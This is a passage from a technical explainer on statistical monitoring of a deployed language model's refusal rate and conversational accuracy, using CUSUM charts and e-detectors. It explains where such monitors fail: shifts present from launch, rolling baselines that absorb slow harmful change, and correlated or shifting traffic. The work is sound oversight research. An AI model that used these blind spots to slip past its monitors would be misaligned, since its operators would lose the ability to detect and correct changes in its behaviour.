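Restarting can also meet a limit on the lifetime chance of a false alarm. The gambler divides a single dollar in advance among all future starting days, instead of bringing a new dollar each day. The total then has an expected value of at most $1 whenever the gambler stops, so an alarm set at $20 again has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely.

The shares have to shrink, because infinitely many of them must add up to no more than a dollar. Saha and Ramdas give starting day s a share proportional to

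1/(s × (1 + ln s)²).

The share for day 366 is about 0.003 cents. To reach $20, it has to grow by a factor of about 590,000, which has a natural logarithm of 13.3. The matched bet adds 0.5 a day to the logarithm, so this takes about 27 days.

| Quiet days before the rise | One test from launch, 5% lifetime limit | Daily restarts, 5% lifetime limit | Daily restarts, ARL of at least 938 |
|---|---|---|---|
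| 0 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| 365 | 371 | 27 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1,006 | 29 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,006 | 35 | 14 |

All the delays are in days and follow the expected path with the matched bet. Restarting reduces the growth of the delay from proportional to logarithmic, but the lifetime limit doesn't let it level off. Saha and Ramdas prove an upper bound of this form, with a delay of about

(ln(1/α) + a term of order ln T)/I,

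where α is the lifetime limit, T the number of observations before the change and I the average evidence per observation after it. For their ARL version, the corresponding delay is ln(A)/I, without T.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas compared the two kinds of lifetime test in a simulation, and restarting shortened the median delay by a factor of up to about 350. Both tests used the same fixed, rather aggressive bet, which loses about 1.05 on the log scale per quiet observation, so restarting would have a smaller advantage over a test with a well-designed adaptive bet.

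No method can remove the logarithm. Suppose the operator divides three years into 50 windows of about 22 days and wants to reliably detect a rise within the window in which it begins. The 5% lifetime limit on false alarms covers all 50 windows together, so at least one window must have a false-alarm chance of 0.1% or less. Detecting a rise in that window takes at least as much evidence as a test at the 0.1% level. Dividing the same 5% among more windows lowers the 0.1% figure, and Saha and Ramdas use this argument to prove a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of windows.

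The lower bound applies to the worst window, so the operator can still favour particular dates. If a new system prompt is due on day 400, the gambler could reserve ten cents of the dollar for that day. A rise that began that day would take about 11 days to detect, and each of the other days would lose only a tenth of its share.

A known end date also helps. With three years of monitoring and equal shares for all 1,095 days, the delay is about 20 days no matter when the rise begins. An e-detector with A = 21,900 has the same delay and the same 5% limit, because 1,095/21,900 is 5%. For a fixed period, the two ways of counting false alarms therefore give practically the same test. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) has a similar result, with delay bounds that differ only by a constant factor when the required ARL is comparable to the change time.

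If the normal rate is unknown, the expected delay under a lifetime limit is infinite. A steady 2.44% might be normal, so the detector must have a probability of at least 1 − α of never signalling on such a stream. It therefore has some chance of never signalling a real rise to 2.44%. For this reason, Saha and Ramdas state their result as a delay that holds with high probability.

### Which users each view suits

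Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the lifetime limit when a false alarm would have unacceptably serious consequences, and the ARL when users can tolerate an occasional one. For a deployed model, the choice depends mostly on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer spends an hour reading refused requests, detecting a rise in 10 days instead of 27 is worth one wasted hour every two or three years. If the alarm takes the model out of service or leads to a public accusation that a provider secretly changed it, avoiding false alarms may be worth the extra weeks.

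The ARL also suits operators who run many charts and restart each one after a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the rate of false alarms on each chart is then the reciprocal of its ARL. A company with 300 charts, each with an ARL of 938 days, should expect about 117 false alarms a year, or one every three days, and can staff for that.

Limiting each chart's lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5% doesn't limit the company's overall chance to 5%. Vovk and colleagues run three tests with a 1% limit each and accept a combined limit of 3%. By the same addition, 300 charts need a limit of 1 in 6,000 each to keep the combined limit at 5%. For a single test with a rise at launch, tightening the limit from 5% to 1 in 6,000 increases the detection delay from 6 days to about 17.

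An operator can also use both kinds of limit in sequence. An alarm from a CUSUM chart with an ARL of 938 days prompts a quiet review, and a new e-process starts on the following day's data. If the e-process reaches 20 within a month, the operator takes the drastic step. Otherwise, the CUSUM chart restarts. Because the new e-process has no earlier drift-free data to outweigh, it would usually confirm a real rise to 2.44% about a week after the first alarm. At most one false alarm in 20 would pass this second stage, so false confirmations would be at least 50 years apart on average.

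## What if the normal rate is unknown or keeps moving?

The calculations so far assumed that the operator knows the normal refusal rate is exactly 2%, that the rate stays there until the shift, and that responses are independent. In practice, the operator must estimate the rate from limited data, and the rate may move for harmless reasons. Errors in the baseline can make false alarms several times as frequent, and they also change which shifts are hard to detect. If a rise to 2.44% is present from day 1, a CUSUM chart with a known baseline detects it within about 10 days on average, but the chart may never detect it if the baseline must be estimated from the same stream.

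### The cost of estimating the baseline

Suppose the operator estimates the normal rate by averaging m days of reference data. If the days are independent, the standard error of the average is 1/√m daily standard deviations. With 100 days this is 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.044 percentage points, so an estimate one standard error too low puts the baseline at about 1.96%.

The error looks harmless, but the CUSUM chart adds it to the sum every day. On normal days the mean of X is now 0.1 instead of 0, and the sum drifts down by 0.4 a day instead of 0.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, Siegmund's approximation gives

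ARL ≈ (e^4.93 − 4.93 − 1) / 0.32 ≈ 415 days,

which is less than half of the 938 days the operator expects. With only 10 days of reference data, the same calculation gives 94 days. About one operator in six would have a baseline at least this far too low.

| Reference days | One standard error (points) | False alarms, baseline too low | False alarms, baseline too high | Delay, baseline too high |
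|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | every 94 days | every 17,600 days | 20 days |
| 30 | 0.08 | every 224 days | every 4,850 days | 15 days |
| 100 | 0.044 | every 415 days | every 2,260 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | every 720 days | every 1,230 days | 11 days |

The delays assume that the rate has already risen to 2.44% on day 1. A baseline that is too high makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. If the operator also runs a sum for falls, an error in either direction raises the total number of false alarms, because the increase from one sum is larger than the decrease from the other. Zwetsloot and Woodall found this pattern for both CUSUM and EWMA charts when they simulated 50,000 sets of reference data. The larger the error in the estimated mean, the sooner the false alarms came.

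In their study, by contrast, an error in the mean hardly affected the single-day rule, but an error in the standard deviation affected it so much that they judged it the most sensitive of the three charts overall. That ranking may not hold for refusal counts, because if responses are independent, the standard deviation follows from the refusal rate and the operator doesn't have to estimate it separately.

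Betting tests have the same problem. Leong simulated one on streams of 500 harmless scores. With a known mean, the false-alarm rate was between 0% and 0.8%, depending on the classifier. When the mean was estimated from 500 sampled scores, the range was 1.0% to 4.5%, and with 2,000 it was 0.2% to 2.2%. The guarantee assumes the true mean, so a test that uses an estimate can exceed its stated false-alarm limit.

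The operator can compensate with a higher threshold. With 100 reference days, raising h from 5 to 6 restores a mean of about 938 days between false alarms even if the baseline is one standard error too low, but adds about two days of delay. With 10 reference days, h would have to be about 10.3, and the delay would double to about 21 days. Checking more responses during the reference period may be a better option. Ten days with 10,000 responses each give as precise an estimate as 100 days with 1,000 each, if the underlying rate doesn't vary from day to day.

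### Charts that learn the baseline as they go

A self-starting chart needs no long reference period, because it updates the baseline with every observation. Lombard and Hawkins describe the version that Hawkins proposed in 1987. On day n, the chart compares the new count Y with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier days:

W = (Y − mean of days 1 to n − 1) / (standard deviation of days 1 to n − 1).

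Early values of W vary more than a standard normal variable because the estimates are rough. To correct for this, the chart multiplies W by √((n − 1)/n) and finds the probability that a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom would produce a smaller value. It then replaces W with the standard normal value that has the same probability below it. If the data are normal and nothing has changed, the results are exactly standard normal and independent. The operator can then use an ordinary CUSUM threshold and get exactly its usual in-control ARL after a warm-up of only a few days. According to Lombard and Hawkins, a chart with fixed estimates needs many hundreds of reference readings to come close to that ARL.

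Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected in 2015 that operators with different warm-up data will have different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires new warm-up data after every restart, so lucky and unlucky warm-ups average out. This is true over many runs, but a chart that averages 938 days between false alarms has only a few runs in a decade, so the objection still matters to someone with a single chart. A company with 300 charts has enough runs for the differences to average out.

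The fresh warm-up also causes a problem when an operator restarts the chart after a repair that didn't work. An ordinary CUSUM signals again about 10 days later, but a self-starting chart would use the raised rate as its new baseline and probably not signal.

Lombard and Hawkins also say that a fully satisfactory self-starting chart exists only for normally distributed data. Counts of about 20 refusals a day are close enough to normal for practical purposes, but counts of two a day are not. For other data they suggest CUSUM charts based on ranks, which use each value's position among the earlier ones and need no warm-up.

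### Why an early shift can be undetectable

A self-starting chart also keeps updating its baseline after a shift. Suppose the rate rises to 2.44% after q days at the normal rate. The first day at the new rate is, on average, one standard deviation above the running mean. After q days at the new rate, the running mean has moved halfway up, because half of the history is now at that rate. The apparent shift is then only 0.5 standard deviations, which equals k, so the sum stops growing.

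The table shows when the expected path of the sum reaches 5. For simplicity, the chart re-estimates only the mean.

| Quiet days before the rise | Days until the expected path reaches 5 |
|---|---|
| 20 | never (it peaks at about 3.8) |
| 30 | 17 |
| 50 | 13 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 400 | 10 |

By this rough calculation, the chart needs about four quiet weeks before the rise to detect it reliably. Random variation will sometimes trigger an alarm after a shorter quiet period, but if that doesn't happen soon after the rise, 2.44% will become the chart's new normal rate. A late shift is therefore easier for this chart to detect, because a long quiet period provides more data on the old rate, whereas in a running-average chart it would dilute the new evidence.

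When the normal rate is unknown, no chart can distinguish a shift present from the first observation from a process that never changed, as Saha and Ramdas point out. The zero-state delay therefore has no useful meaning, and neither does a worst-case delay that includes it.

They also limit what is possible shortly afterwards. If a detector has at most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm, then after T quiet observations

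P(it ever signals) ≤ (T × D + ln 2) / ln(1/α),

where D measures how much one quiet observation tells the old distribution apart from the new one. In the running example D is 0.5 per day. With α = 5%, the chance of ever signalling is at most 40% after one quiet day and 90% after four. With α = 0.1%, it is at most 17% after one day and 61% after seven. These are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse. Saha and Ramdas prove a similar result for detectors that limit the ARL.

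The detector performs much better when the change comes late. It considers every possible constant rate and signals only when the data contradict all of them. If the rate rises from 2% to 2.44% on day 400, the first 399 days rule out a constant 2.44%, and the days after the rise gradually rule out a constant 2%. When the quiet period is long enough, the delay approaches the theoretical delay for a known baseline. In a simulation with 500 quiet observations, a shift of one standard deviation and a guaranteed ARL of at least 1,000, the average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 13.8. An older method that repeatedly computes confidence intervals averaged 28.5.

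This is why the baseline for a new release has to come from outside the stream. That baseline must come from the same kind of requests as the stream, or the chart will signal a difference between two groups of users.

### A decline that starts at turn 1

The same problem can arise within a single conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 100-turn tasks such as keeping a budget or tracking warehouse stock, with 30 dialogues per model. Each turn included a change to the figures and a question with an exact answer, so each turn is one observation.

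When the models saw the whole conversation, including their own earlier answers, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause the drop. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% when a correct summary of the current figures replaced it. These are not the strongest current models, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test the more capable Gemma 4 31B, so the size of the drop may not be the same in stronger models. But any decline that starts immediately poses the same difficulty for monitoring.

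Şenol had planned to set the alarm thresholds using dialogues of constant difficulty, but accuracy collapsed in those too, so they could not show normal behaviour. Most versions of the accuracy monitor had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers were little help either. In GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed.

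The summary condition removed the early collapse and left only the changes Şenol had scheduled, which made the questions harder at turn 34 or turn 51. In this condition, a CUSUM chart on the 20-turn average of accuracy detected drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. The chart's rules were developed on GPT-4o-mini and then frozen.

The monitor was part of the problem because it could not signal before turn 40. It needed 20 turns to form its first average and then ignored the first 20 averages. In two thirds of the drifting dialogues, the first change came at turn 34. Şenol later tested a CUSUM without this waiting period. It used single turns instead of averages, with turns 1–30 as its baseline, and caught 13 of 18 drifting dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, 14 for Llama and 15 for Gemma.

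This is a large improvement, but Şenol designed the second monitor after seeing the first one fail, and it did not reliably control false alarms. With thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, it raised no false alarms in that model's 12 dialogues without a change but three in Llama's 12. Zero alarms in 12 dialogues are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%, so this is unsurprising. A baseline of 30 turns is also imprecise, with a standard error of about seven percentage points if the true accuracy is 80%.

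The second monitor could not have caught the early collapse, because it would have happened during the monitor's 30-turn baseline. Şenol suggests comparing the model's answer with its answer to the same question without the conversation history. This comparison needs no initial stable period, because both answers come from the same turn. Combining several conversations turn by turn helps detect later changes. In simulations with one conversation, a drop had to be about 50 percentage points to be detected reliably within 33 turns. Combining six conversations reduced this to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

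### When harmless traffic changes

Even a precise baseline is wrong if it comes from traffic unlike what the test will monitor. Leong set the window test's threshold on harmless prompts from one source, then ran it on a harmless mixture that also included assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn exchanges. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixture instead lowered the rate to 2.6%.

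The CUSUM results conflict. False alarms rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not reconcile the two and rightly makes no claim that the CUSUM is robust. Either result is plausible. If a new mixture raises the average score by less than k, the sum still drifts down between alarms, but if it raises the average by more than k, the sum climbs steadily until it triggers a false alarm. A modest difference in the baseline could therefore produce very different results.

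The refusal-rate chart is just as vulnerable. Suppose traffic changed half as much as in the earlier example, with one in twenty requests shifting from a kind refused 1% of the time to a kind refused 5.4% of the time. The overall refusal rate would rise to 2.22%, and the chart would signal after about 38 days on average.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on representative traffic. The sample has to cover the variety of later traffic, and one taken in March may miss exam season and the summer holidays. A threshold wide enough for varied traffic will usually delay detection of a real fault.

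Alternatively, the operator can adjust the baseline to each day's requests. Suppose that on a normal day 227 of the 1,000 sampled requests are sensitive. The expected number of refusals is then 227 × 5.4% + 773 × 1% ≈ 20. On a day with 277 sensitive requests, it is about 22.2, and the operator should compare that day's count with 22.2. The adjustment works only if someone can sort the requests and knows the normal refusal rate for each kind.

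*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general version for hospitals, where doctors' use of a model's predictions gradually changes which patients are available for checking it. The CUSUM chart compares each outcome with an estimate based only on earlier data. To set the chart's dynamic limits, the software repeatedly simulates outcomes for the patients who have actually arrived, assuming nothing has changed, and runs the chart on each simulated sequence. It then sets each day's limit so that the share of sequences with a false alarm follows a schedule chosen in advance. The limits therefore account for both the estimated baseline and a changing mix of patients.

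One chart monitored a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The first 200 patients served as the baseline, monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. Possible causes included new medication practices and the pandemic's effect on who had surgery, but the chart could not distinguish between them.

The method doesn't help with faults at launch because the operator must assume that the first stretch of data is free of drift. This is probably its most serious limitation for a newly released language model. The operator must also set an end date for monitoring in advance, and needs observed outcomes, a model of how they depend on the inputs, and enough computing power for the simulations.

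### Weekly cycles

Refusal rates may also differ between weekdays and weekends. Suppose the rate is 2.1% on weekdays and 1.75% at weekends, which averages 2% over the week. By a rough calculation, false alarms from the CUSUM chart would be only about 10% more frequent, because the lower weekend rate offsets most of the effect of the higher weekday rate. If the difference were twice as large, false alarms would be about 60% more frequent.

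The weekly cycle causes more error if the reference period doesn't cover whole weeks. Ten days starting on a Saturday include four weekend days, which makes the expected baseline about 0.09 standard deviations too low, even before any sampling error. Using complete weeks avoids this.

The operator can also keep a separate baseline for each day of the week. With 100 reference days there are only about 14 Mondays, so each baseline is imprecise, but the errors partly cancel over a week, and the average error is about the same as with a single baseline. A yearly cycle is much harder to correct for because a new model has no data from previous years.

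### Responses that move together

Correlation between responses in the same conversation can make the daily rate vary much more. Suppose the day's 1,000 responses come from 200 conversations with five responses each, and the correlation between any two responses in the same conversation is 0.2. The variance of the daily rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be if the responses were independent, and the standard deviation is 0.59 percentage points instead of 0.44. If the operator still uses 0.44, the chart will raise a false alarm about every 121 days instead of every 938.

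Sampling only one response per conversation would require 1,000 conversations a day. Leong similarly recommends sampling at the boundaries between sessions, but cautions that this may not remove all the dependence.

The operator could instead measure how much the daily rate varied during the reference period. This captures clustering within each day, whatever its cause, but it adds a second estimate that can be wrong. With 100 days of data, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 7%. An estimate that is 7% too low cuts the mean time to a false alarm from 938 days to about 500, even if the baseline rate is correct.

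A detector can also model the dependence. Saha and Ramdas give a version for yes-or-no data in which the chance of a refusal depends on whether the previous response was a refusal. It keeps its false-alarm guarantee without knowing either chance in advance. It would also detect a change in how refusals cluster, even if the overall rate stayed at 2%. The guarantee holds only if the dependence has this simple form, and responses from many overlapping conversations may not fit it.

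### Fixed and rolling baselines

For long deployments in which harmless traffic gradually changes, Leong recommends a rolling baseline, which uses only recent data. Such adaptive baselines adjust to ordinary change, but Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that they can also adjust to a slow harmful change, so the chart misses it.

An operator who uses a rolling baseline for live traffic can keep a fixed one for probe prompts, since the mix of probes never changes. When the provider announces a deliberate change, the operator should check that the new rate is acceptable before collecting new reference data for the probes.
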